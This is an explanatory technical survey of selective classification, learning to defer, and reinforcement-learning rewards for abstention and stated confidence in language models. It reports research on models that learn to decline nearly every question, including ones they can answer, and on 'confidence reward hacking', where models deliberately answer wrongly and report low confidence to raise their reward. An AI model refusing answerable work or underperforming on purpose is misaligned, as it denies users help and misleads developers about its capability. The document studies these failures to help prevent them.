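
| Coverage | Plain classifier | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

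At 70% coverage of the 10,000 test images, the three systems made roughly 29, 22 and 30 errors, so the differences are smaller than the percentages make them look.

### How much the rejection output adds

Deep Gamblers has the lowest error rate even at 100% coverage, where it rejects nothing. At least part of its lead must therefore come from a better classifier.

A more direct test keeps the trained network but ignores its rejection output, and instead rejects cases whose highest class probability is low. If the rejection output were the source of the gain, this should make the results worse. When researchers tried it in 2022, the results improved at every coverage and on every dataset they used, without extra computation.

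*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes the same swap in a larger comparison. These are its error rates on one dataset.

| Coverage | Plain classifier | SelectiveNet, using its selection score | SelectiveNet, using its highest class probability | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 28.4% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 18.0% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
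| 80% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 15.0% | 26.1% |
| 70% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 12.7% | 24.4% |

Each figure has a margin of about 0.3 or 0.4 points, so the first three columns are practically tied. SelectiveNet's selection score added nothing to the class probabilities, and its special training barely improved on the plain classifier. Deep Gamblers did much worse because it learned a worse classifier, with an error rate of 29% at 99% coverage, compared with 21% for the plain classifier. Results from one dataset can't establish a general ranking, but they show that the 2019 order doesn't hold everywhere.

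*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) helps explain when a learned score could still be useful. It compares a system's accuracy at each coverage level with that of a perfect ranking of the same answers. It bounds the gap by the sum of five terms: unavoidable noise in the labels, the limits of the classifier, errors in the ranking, the finite size of the dataset, and a remainder for problems such as a shift in the data.

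In the running example, the system is right on 78.3% of the 60 questions where its confidence is highest, while a perfect ranking would reach 95%. None of this 16.7-point gap comes from how the system ranks its five groups, which are already in the right order. No rejection output could do better without more information about the questions.

In experiments, Rabanser and Papernot found that noise and limited classifiers can account for large gaps, which fits the 2022 result. Standard recalibration had little effect on the gap, but scores that use the network's internal features or combine several models reduced some ranking errors. A learned score can therefore be useful if it uses information that the class probabilities lack.

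### Training on AURC

Another option is to drop the rejection output and use AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages, as the loss. This leaves no rejection cost or target coverage to choose. The classifier also can't learn to reject everything, because the loss assumes an answer to every case.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way. They continued training for 30 passes, replacing the error count with the standard classification loss and giving more weight to confident cases. Compared with continued ordinary training, one version of the AURC loss reduced AURC by 5% to 13% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and by 2% to 5% on CIFAR-100. Training with SELE, the simpler approximation that estimates AURC badly, worked about as well. Estimating AURC accurately seems to matter much more for reporting results than for training.

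However, AURC gives the most confident tenth of cases about 33% of the total weight and the least confident tenth about 0.5%, so training does little to improve accuracy on the hardest cases. This is fine if the system will always reject those cases, but it is a problem if the user later wants nearly every case answered.

In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) object instead that the weights depend on the order of cases within the very confident group, which usually means little. Their loss stops increasing the weight above a chosen level of confidence. If that level is the median, a case at the 99th percentile has a weight of 1.4 instead of 4.6. They designed the loss to improve calibration, and their competitive calibration results don't show whether it also improves selection.

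### Learning to defer

The fixed-cost loss penalizes every rejection equally, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Learning to defer also counts the errors of the person who receives the rejected case. In the standard design, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) credits to Mozannar and Sontag, a rejector chooses between the classifier's answer and an expert's, and the loss is 1 if the chosen answer is wrong. Some versions add a penalty c for each deferral. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains that the best rule is then to defer only if the expert's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least c.

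This decision depends on the expert as well as on the classifier's confidence, so a separate rejection output is much easier to justify here than in the earlier designs.

However, including the expert can stop the classifier from learning from the cases it defers. Suppose a clinic has 600 routine scans and 400 unusual ones, its doctors read 85% of each kind correctly, and there is no penalty for deferring. Partway through training, the classifier gets 90% of the routine scans and 60% of the unusual ones right, so the system defers all the unusual ones to the doctors. If the loss counts only the answers that the system uses, the classifier's predictions on those scans no longer affect it. Further training improves accuracy on the routine scans, but the classifier may lose some of what it had learned about the unusual ones. The table compares this outcome with that of a classifier that keeps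 training on all the scans.

| Classifier | Routine scans | Unusual scans | Correct with doctors | Correct without doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through training | 90% | 60% | 880 | 780 |
| Trained only on what it keeps | 92% | 50% | 892 | 752 |
| Trained on all scans | 90% | 90% | 900 | 900 |

Specializing improves the combined result from 880 to 892 correct readings, although the classifier gets worse on its own. This is a sensible division of labour if the network is too small to learn both kinds of scan. But if it could have learned the unusual scans too, deferring them early in training loses 8 correct readings. Further training can't easily reverse this, because raising the classifier's accuracy on unusual scans from 50% to 55% doesn't improve the combined result while the doctors' accuracy is 85%.

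The clinic also becomes dependent on its doctors. The standard design assumes that an expert's ability stays the same. If the doctors' accuracy on unusual scans fell to 55%, the specialized system would get only 772 scans right, and switching to the classifier alone would lower that to 752.

A designer can avoid this by keeping a loss term for the correct label of every case, including deferred ones, much as SelectiveNet's auxiliary output does. They can also finish training the classifier before adding the rejector.

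A penalty for deferring can weaken learning even when the loss covers every case. One common surrogate loss sets each option's training target by subtracting its penalty from the highest penalty. When the expert is wrong, the penalty is 0 for the correct label, 1 for each wrong label and 1 + c for deferring, so the correct label gets a target of 1 + c and each wrong label gets c. With 100 classes and c = 0.1, the correct label's target is 1.1, while the targets for the 99 wrong labels add up to 9.9. The correct label still has the largest target but only 10% of the total, so a classifier with limited data can easily confuse it with another label.

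*When More Experts Hurt* describes two remedies from earlier work. One estimates the deferral rule after the classifier has finished training, and the other changes the loss to remove the weight on wrong labels.

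## Rewarding "I don't know" in reinforcement learning

The classifiers in the last section reject cases through a special output or a threshold. A language model abstains by writing "I don't know", so a developer can teach it to abstain by giving those words their own reward during reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried this on several small open models. Some learned to make far fewer errors with little downside, but others learned to decline every question.

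### The three-way reward

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually rewards correct answers and treats every other response alike. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects abstention under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same question. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", and both earn −1. Both rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. If the group also contains a correct answer, training discourages abstaining as much as being wrong. In the paper's runs with this reward, abstention soon fell to almost zero.

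The three-way reward uses the payoffs from Chow's rule, with 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. When Wei and colleagues trained with λ = 1, abstention became more common in groups where every attempted answer was wrong and less common in groups with at least one correct answer.

A rational agent would follow Chow's rule under this reward, but a model in training doesn't choose the best policy for each question separately. Each training step slightly changes weights that all the questions share, in whatever direction improves the average reward at that moment. Che and colleagues explain how these steps can produce a model that abstains on nearly everything.

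### How a model can learn to decline everything

Their analysis describes the choice between answering and abstaining by a number v for each question. The chance of answering is

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

which is 99.3% at v = 5, 50% at v = 0 and 0.7% at v = −5. If the answer would be correct with probability q, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The expected reward is therefore σ(v) × m, and its gradient with respect to v is

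σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × m.

The usual KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value, v₀. With a coefficient β, the pull is

β × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × (v₀ − v).

Both expressions contain the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0066 at v = −5 and 0.00005 at v = −10. So as the model stops answering, the reward gradient and the pull back towards the starting model both shrink.

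The KL penalty is also too small to prevent total abstention. If a model starts out answering 88% of the time, never answering has a KL divergence of −ln(0.12), or about 2.1, from the starting model. With a typical coefficient of 0.01, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.02 points per question.

This would matter little if v could move independently for each question, because v would then rise where m is positive and fall where m is negative, which is Chow's rule apart from a small error near the threshold. But when questions share weights, updates for some questions also change v for others. In the running example with λ = 3, the five groups of questions have m values of 0.8, 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −2.6. The average is −0.72, so if the model can't yet tell the groups apart, the early steps lower v for all of them. Once the model rarely answers the first two groups, the shared factor is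 tiny for them too, and the reward for answering them has almost no effect on the weights.

The average reward rises throughout training, even as the model stops answering. Answering all 100 questions scores −72, answering none scores 0, and the best policy scores 20, so a model that goes from answering everything to answering nothing gains 72 of the 92 points available. Che and colleagues prove that the model's remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the reward curve looks like ordinary learning. A developer would need to plot coverage to notice that the model has stopped answering.

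In the class of models that the proofs cover, collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, which happens when the model's mean accuracy is below the abstention threshold. The model must decide whether to answer using a signal that has a limited range and is shared across questions. The model must also be able to abstain during training.

The signal's limited range also explains why recovery is possible but slow. The model can learn to separate good questions from bad ones by giving the signal more weight, but that weight grows only logarithmically with training time.

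Some common adjustments to training don't help. A bonus for varied responses contains the same vanishing factor. Discarding groups in which every response earned the same reward speeds up the collapse per training step and leaves it unchanged per sampled response. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence does help, because the penalty then grows without limit as answers disappear. This keeps the answer rate above a floor, but the floor is roughly proportional to β, so it is low at typical values of β.

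### How normalization erases the penalty

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division can cancel the penalty the designer chose, for example when a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one answer.

| The one answer | Its reward | Distance from group average | Standard deviation | Normalized reward |
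|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.875 | 0.331 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −3.94 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 100 | −100 | −87.5 | 33.1 | −2.65 |

The normalized reward is √7 for a correct answer and −√7 for a wrong one, whatever the penalty λ is, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. If the answer is correct with probability q, its average normalized reward is (2q − 1) × √7, which is positive when q is above 1/2. The threshold for answering is therefore 50%, even if the designer set a penalty of 9 to make it 90%.

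This happens only when answers are rare within a group. When they are common, normalization changes the speed of learning but keeps the intended threshold. With a penalty of 9 and a 70% chance of being right, training therefore makes answers rarer only until there is about one per group. Group size then determines how often the model makes guesses that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

Che and colleagues confirmed this by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter gate on features from a frozen language model. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the behaviour switched fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. They didn't train a full model to test it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also calculate that dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold, and they leave this division out of their own training.

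### The collapse in a full model

To test the collapse, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on short factual questions. For 80% of the training questions, the model was right 15–35% of the time, and for the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. A penalty of 4.5 put the threshold at 82%. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer. They didn't divide rewards by the standard deviation, so normalization can't explain the result.

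In all three runs, each with a different random seed, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002.

When the model was forced to answer, with 256 attempts per question, 94–97% of its answers were correct at every stage. A system with that accuracy should answer nearly all of these questions even with a penalty of 4.5, so the model was abstaining too often.

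A control experiment used the same questions and random numbers but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping their KL penalty. The median probability of answering an easy question stayed at 1.000 at every measurement in all three runs, so the losses on hard questions must have stopped the model from answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with a reward gradient of 108 in the control.

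A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model also collapsed, but later recovered. This version was already fairly cautious, initially answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when offered the chance to abstain. Its median probability of answering the easy questions fell to near 0.0001 within ten steps and stayed there for about 6,000 steps, so stopping training at step 5,000 would have produced a model that declined nearly everything. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the median returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65.

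These experiments are good evidence that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but weaker evidence of how often it will happen, because both models come from the same family and the researchers built the question mix to satisfy their first condition. They also haven't tested freely phrased refusals that don't start with a designated symbol.

### Training a separate confidence report

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence report c, and a threshold decides which answers to release only once the system is in use. The reward is

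α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, without which a model could gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose and reporting low confidence. Che and colleagues set α to 2.

If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward changes with the reported confidence c at a rate of 2(q − c). For a question with q = 0.9 and a report of 0, that rate is 1.8. The gradient towards an accurate report is therefore largest when the report is furthest off, whereas in the gated model the gradient disappears. In simulations, the problem returned when the score was made flat for every report below the threshold, and reports settled at the threshold instead of moving to their true values.

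With the same question mix, the smaller model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In both cases a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a model would learn equally well to state its confidence in words.

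Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained with the three-way reward on maths problems to one trained to state its confidence, whose answers they filtered with a threshold on that confidence. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the three-way reward gave better scores when errors were penalized, especially at high penalties. So training a model to report its confidence isn't always the better choice, and it seems most useful where the conditions for collapse hold.

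### Runs in which the three-way reward worked

The strongest positive results come from TruthRL. Wei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a penalty of 1. They tested both models with and without documents to consult. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, λ = 1 |
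|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The three-way reward halved the errors made under the two-way reward, with a loss of fewer than 4 correct answers per 100 questions. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong. Across four sets of questions, correct answers fell further, from 52.2% to 44.4%, but errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. The three-way reward is therefore better if avoiding about four errors is worth losing one correct answer.

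Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and concluded that 0 gives the best balance. That conclusion depends partly on their score, which gives no credit for abstaining. The model trained with a reward of 0.5 made fewer errors (15.8%) and abstained more often (33.7%) than the model trained with a reward of 0. If abstaining is worth half a point, the first model scores about 52 and the second about 49.

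More elaborate rewards have not clearly helped. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question before training and gave a full point for abstaining whenever none was correct. Combined with the three-way reward, this lowered the average score slightly, perhaps because the model kept learning while the labels stayed the same. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a reward of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining, where p̂ is the model's estimated success rate on the question. On a hard question, this reward raises the group's average, so a rare correct answer exceeds that average by less. If a group of eight has one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, and p̂ is 1/8, the normalized reward for the correct answer falls from 2.12 to 1.47. In a short test, this version lowered accuracy by 0.76% and improved abstention F1 by only 0.15%.

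Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, which shows the effect of the penalty's size more clearly. On logic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. Its error rate was below 2%, compared with about 15% for a model trained without a penalty. Asking the same model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%, so some of those abstentions were on puzzles it could solve.

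Higher penalties produced something close to the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. It continued to abstain on more than 95% of the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

On hard maths problems, a larger Qwen model showed a smoother tradeoff. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstention from almost nothing to 34%. With a penalty of 1, the model got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 led to about 25 fewer correct answers and 3.5 fewer errors per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error exceeds about 7 points.

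A single model trained to read the penalty from its prompt responded in the right direction, but only weakly. Training with a range of stated penalties therefore didn't fully solve the problem described in the section on open rubrics, that models barely adjusted to the numbers they were given.

### Accuracy compared with the threshold

Much of the disagreement can be explained by comparing each model's accuracy with the threshold its reward implies. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because it varied the abstention reward for two models on the same medical exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an abstention reward of a puts the threshold at (1 + a) / 2.

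The next table shows the model's accuracy before training, except for the logic puzzles and hard maths, where it shows the accuracy of a similar model trained without a penalty. The school maths results come from Bottman and Oblomkov.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Threshold | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, medical exams | 47% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Granite 2B, medical exams | 47% | 50% | 78% |
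| Granite 2B, medical exams | 47% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, medical exams | 68% | 50% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B, medical exams | 68% | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, school maths | 70% | About 75% | At most 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, school maths | 70% | About 90% | At least 97% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, logic puzzles | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 49% | 75% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, hard maths | 89% | 91% | 34% |

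No model in the table collapsed when its accuracy was above the threshold, which fits the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. But Jha and colleagues tested each model on only about 100 questions, so their percentages could easily be off by 10 points.

Very high abstention also isn't always a failure of training. Granite raised its net score with a penalty of 1 from about −4 to 9 by declining 78% of the questions. With an abstention reward of 0.3, abstaining on everything earned 30 points per 100 questions. The version trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned about 32 under the same rule, so answering gained little. Only something like a forced-answer test can distinguish a model that abstains for this reason from one that abstains on questions it could answer correctly.

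In three rows, low accuracy didn't cause a collapse. One reason is that accuracy can improve during training. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a race between learning to take a guaranteed reward and learning to earn a larger one. They tested this on logic problems, where a model could make an unchecked claim for the guaranteed reward or attempt a proof for the larger one. They trained nine pairs of models, and at the start the guaranteed reward was better than the average reward for attempting a proof. One run in each pair rewarded only valid proofs, and the other rewarded attempts at random with the same average. Five of the nine models rewarded for valid proofs kept attempting them until the end of training, but none of the nine rewarded at random did. The same race could explain why the school maths model kept answering at a threshold of 75%, though that was a single run.

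The two larger models with low accuracy may have been better at telling hard questions from easy ones, which would weaken the second condition. Normalization could also have helped Llama by moving the threshold towards 50% once answers became rare. For the hard maths result, Mohamadi and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest validation reward, so a temporary collapse wouldn't appear in the table.

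Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because training on curated questions or with documents gave answering a positive average reward. This is plausible for the results with documents, but less so for those without. Without documents, Llama trained with the two-way reward answered everything and scored −14.5 on CRAG. If the training questions were similar, answering had a negative average reward in training too. Yet Llama trained with the three-way reward still answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and abstained on 45%.

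### The question mix and the starting model

Changing the mix of questions can cause a collapse even when the reward stays the same. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about who held a post or played for a team at a given time. The model earned 1 for recognizing an unanswerable question, up to 2 for correctly answering an answerable one, and nothing for mistakes or unwarranted abstentions.

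When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model recognized only 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions and got 43.4% of all test questions exactly right. When half were unanswerable, it declined all 2,866 test questions, including the 2,544 that had answers, and so scored 11.2%, the always-abstain baseline.

In the balanced mix, always abstaining earned 0.5 points on average. Always answering would have earned more only if the model averaged more than 1 point on the answerable questions, roughly what it achieved after training on the original mix. Early in training, the model could not yet answer that well, so abstaining was the better option, and it was also much easier to learn.

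The abstention that the model did learn from the original mix transferred badly. Before any training, it declined 83% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD v2, a reading test, and 71% of the answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the questions about time, it declined less than 1% of the unanswerable questions (11 of 1,531). TruthRL transferred better to school maths problems, which Llama hadn't trained on. Llama's error rate on them fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its correct answers rose slightly.

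The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only reward abstentions that the model produces. Granite abstained with "I don't know" on 0.03% of open-ended maths problems before training and on none afterwards, even though the reward favored abstaining over a wrong answer. Jha and colleagues therefore tried supervised fine-tuning first, with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model had got wrong. Granite then abstained on 44% of the problems with an abstention reward of −0.5 and on 96% with a reward of 0. But it also became much worse at maths. Even with the lowest abstention reward, where it answered nearly every problem, it got 25% right, compared with 46% before.

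The same fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the medical questions. With an abstention reward of 0, Granite abstained on 7% of them, compared with 78% without the fine-tuning. Another version of the fine-tuning used "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions. With a reward of −0.25, the resulting model abstained on 21% and was right on 49% of the rest, about the same as the original model's 48%, so it had mostly learned to skip questions at random.

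Bottman and Oblomkov's results suggest that training for abstention could begin with a small error penalty and increase it as accuracy improves, though they haven't tested this. On their harder logic problems, they first rewarded a model only for valid proofs, then added the guaranteed reward for the unchecked claim. In three runs, the model gave the truthful verdict on at least 67% of the relevant problems throughout, while models trained with both rewards from the start fell to 4–15%. Deep Gamblers avoided a similar collapse by learning to classify before it could earn any reward for abstaining.

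### Answers that contain many claims

In a long answer, a model can abstain by leaving out claims, without saying "I don't know". A reward for factual precision, the share of stated claims that are correct, encourages this for the same reason that precision encourages a model to answer fewer questions. Suppose a model could include ten claims in a biography. Four of them each have a 95% chance of being correct, three have an 80% chance and three have a 60% chance.

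| Claims included | Expected correct | Precision | Net score, λ = 1 | Net score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | **95%** | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 6.2 | 88.6% | 5.4 | **3.8** |
| 10 | 8.0 | 80% | **6.0** | 2.0 |

Rewarding a model for precision, the share of its claims that are correct, favors the shortest biography. The experiments in this section all use questions with one short answer, so they don't show how far training would push a model toward shorter responses. A developer can reduce this incentive by giving each claim a net score and adding up the scores, or by also rewarding the share of important facts that the answer includes.

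## Rewarding stated confidence instead of abstention

A developer can also train a model without rewarding "I don't know". In the design that Che and colleagues used to prevent the collapse, the model outputs an answer and a confidence level for every question, and software withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Customers can then set different thresholds for the same model, which is hard to do with a model that learned to abstain under one fixed penalty.

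The design works only if the model reports its confidence honestly. Rewards that encourage honest reports have existed for decades, but people designed them for forecasters who can't affect the outcomes they predict. A language model chooses its own answers, so it can predict that it will be wrong and then give a wrong answer to make the prediction correct.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives points to a stated probability after the outcome is known. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the highest expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. As a reward, it is

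−(Y − c)²,

where c is the confidence report and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a report of 0.7, a correct answer loses 0.09 points and a wrong one loses 0.49.

If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward is

−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = −(c − q)² − q(1 − q).

The reported confidence c affects only the first term, which is highest when c equals q. The squaring is essential because if the reward were minus the plain distance between Y and c, a model that was right 70% of the time would lose 0.42 points on average by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

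The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. It gives ln(c) for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so its penalty has no upper limit. A wrong answer loses 4.6 points at a stated confidence of 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, whereas the Brier score never subtracts more than 1.

### How a model can gain by failing

An honest model still earns the second term of the formula, −q(1 − q). This term is 0 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it is lowest at q = 1/2. Below q = 1/2, making the answer more likely to be wrong raises the reward. A model that writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt at any question it isn't certain to get right.

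Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding 1 point for a correct answer, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). An honest model then earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. This rises with q, so the model always gains by improving its answers.

The relative size of the two parts matters. If a developer doubles the Brier term, perhaps to get better calibration, an honest model earns

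q − 2q(1 − q) = 2q² − q.

This is negative whenever q is below 1/2, so failing on purpose and reporting 0% confidence scores higher than an honest attempt. Adding 1 point to the log score instead of the Brier score raises the break-even point to about 0.65. The table shows the score for an honest attempt in each of the five groups of the running example. Deliberate failure scores 0 in every column.

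| Chance of being correct | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |

With the doubled Brier term, the best policy is to fail on the last 40 questions, which gives up 10 expected correct answers. With the log score, the best policy is to fail on the last 60, which gives up 22.

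Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They point out that it can be partial. A model that could get a question right 40% of the time can write gibberish on half of its attempts and report 20% confidence. Its reports remain perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test wouldn't reveal the problem.

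### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this incentive. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with report c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Under a proper rule, an honest model earns

V(q) = q × f(q) + (1 − q) × g(q),

and the slope of V is f(q) − g(q). Getting better at a question therefore pays as long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one with the same report. Since f rises and g falls as the report increases, a developer only needs to compare them at a report of zero.

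The Brier score alone fails this check, because a correct answer reported at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. RLCR adds 1 point for correctness, so both answers earn 0 and it just passes. With the doubled Brier term, the scores are again −1 and 0, so the reward fails. The reward in Che and colleagues' repair experiment passes by 1 point.

No finite bonus for correctness makes the log score safe at every report, because f(c) falls without limit as c approaches zero. Damani and colleagues exclude the log score for this reason, but a developer can still use it by limiting the range of reports. Tan and colleagues calculate that if the log term has a weight of about 0.19, the reward is safe for reports above 1/203 (about 0.5%), and they suggest rounding lower reports up to that value.

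The RLCR reward also follows from Chow's rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, an abstention earns 0, and the system answers whenever its stated confidence c exceeds the threshold t. The average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then c − c²/2 for a correct answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 2c − c² and −c², which is the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains the same reward by averaging over uniformly distributed thresholds. A developer who uses this reward is in effect training for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

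Tan and colleagues prove that, up to constant amounts for correct and wrong answers, every safe reward is a weighted average of this kind. The weights determine which errors in reported confidence lower the expected reward most. For a single threshold, the scale with a penalty of t / (1 − t) leads to the same behaviour as the scale above. Averaging it uniformly over thresholds, however, gives a different reward: c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, reporting 90% instead of 80% then lowers the expected reward by 0.039 points, while reporting 70% lowers it by 0.019. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.01. The logarithmic version may suit a developer who is mainly worried about overconfidence.

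### What the models learned

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on HotpotQA-Modified. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The modified version randomly removes two of the supplied passages, so some questions lose passages they depend on. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
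| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The safe reward barely reduced accuracy. The doubled Brier term removed about a sixth of the correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, as the theory predicts. Near the end of training, some models abstained strategically by writing "Unknown" and reporting 0% confidence, although the reward included no credit for abstaining.

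A user with a high threshold might not notice that the model has stopped trying to answer hard questions, because the software would have withheld most of those answers anyway. But a user with a lower threshold loses correct answers. The developer also can't use reinforcement learning to improve the model on those questions, because it works by rewarding occasional successes, and the model no longer makes the attempts that could produce them.

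An unsafe reward didn't always do damage. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, the model trained with the doubled Brier term got 31.9% of the hard questions right, compared with 32.3% for the model rewarded for correctness alone. On DeepMath-103K, another set of maths problems, the same reward reduced accuracy from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. Tan and colleagues leave the cause of this difference open. Part of the reason may be that small steps towards failure increase the reward only when q is below 1/4, so a model that starts above 1/4 on most questions could stay there. Its accuracy early in training would then matter more than its final accuracy.

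A reward that passes the check gives the model no reason to fail on purpose, but training can still go wrong in other ways. The uneven version with the logarithm passes, yet its accuracy on DeepMath-103K was only 33% on easy questions, 23% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones. Rewarding correctness alone gave 53%, 39% and 42%.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence. The training questions came from a version of HotpotQA with none, one or both of the relevant passages removed from each question. The researchers measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. This error was 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone and 0.03 for the model trained with RLCR. Their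 accuracies were 63.0% and 62.1%, respectively.

Most of that gain came from the reward rather than the written discussion of uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model for the same discussion lowered its calibration error only to 0.34. Leaving the discussion out of RLCR's answers raised its error to 0.09 and shortened its responses by more than half.

The result on maths was weaker. RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers did equally well. The second model was also better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. Running two models roughly doubles the compute, which is the main argument for having one model both answer and judge.

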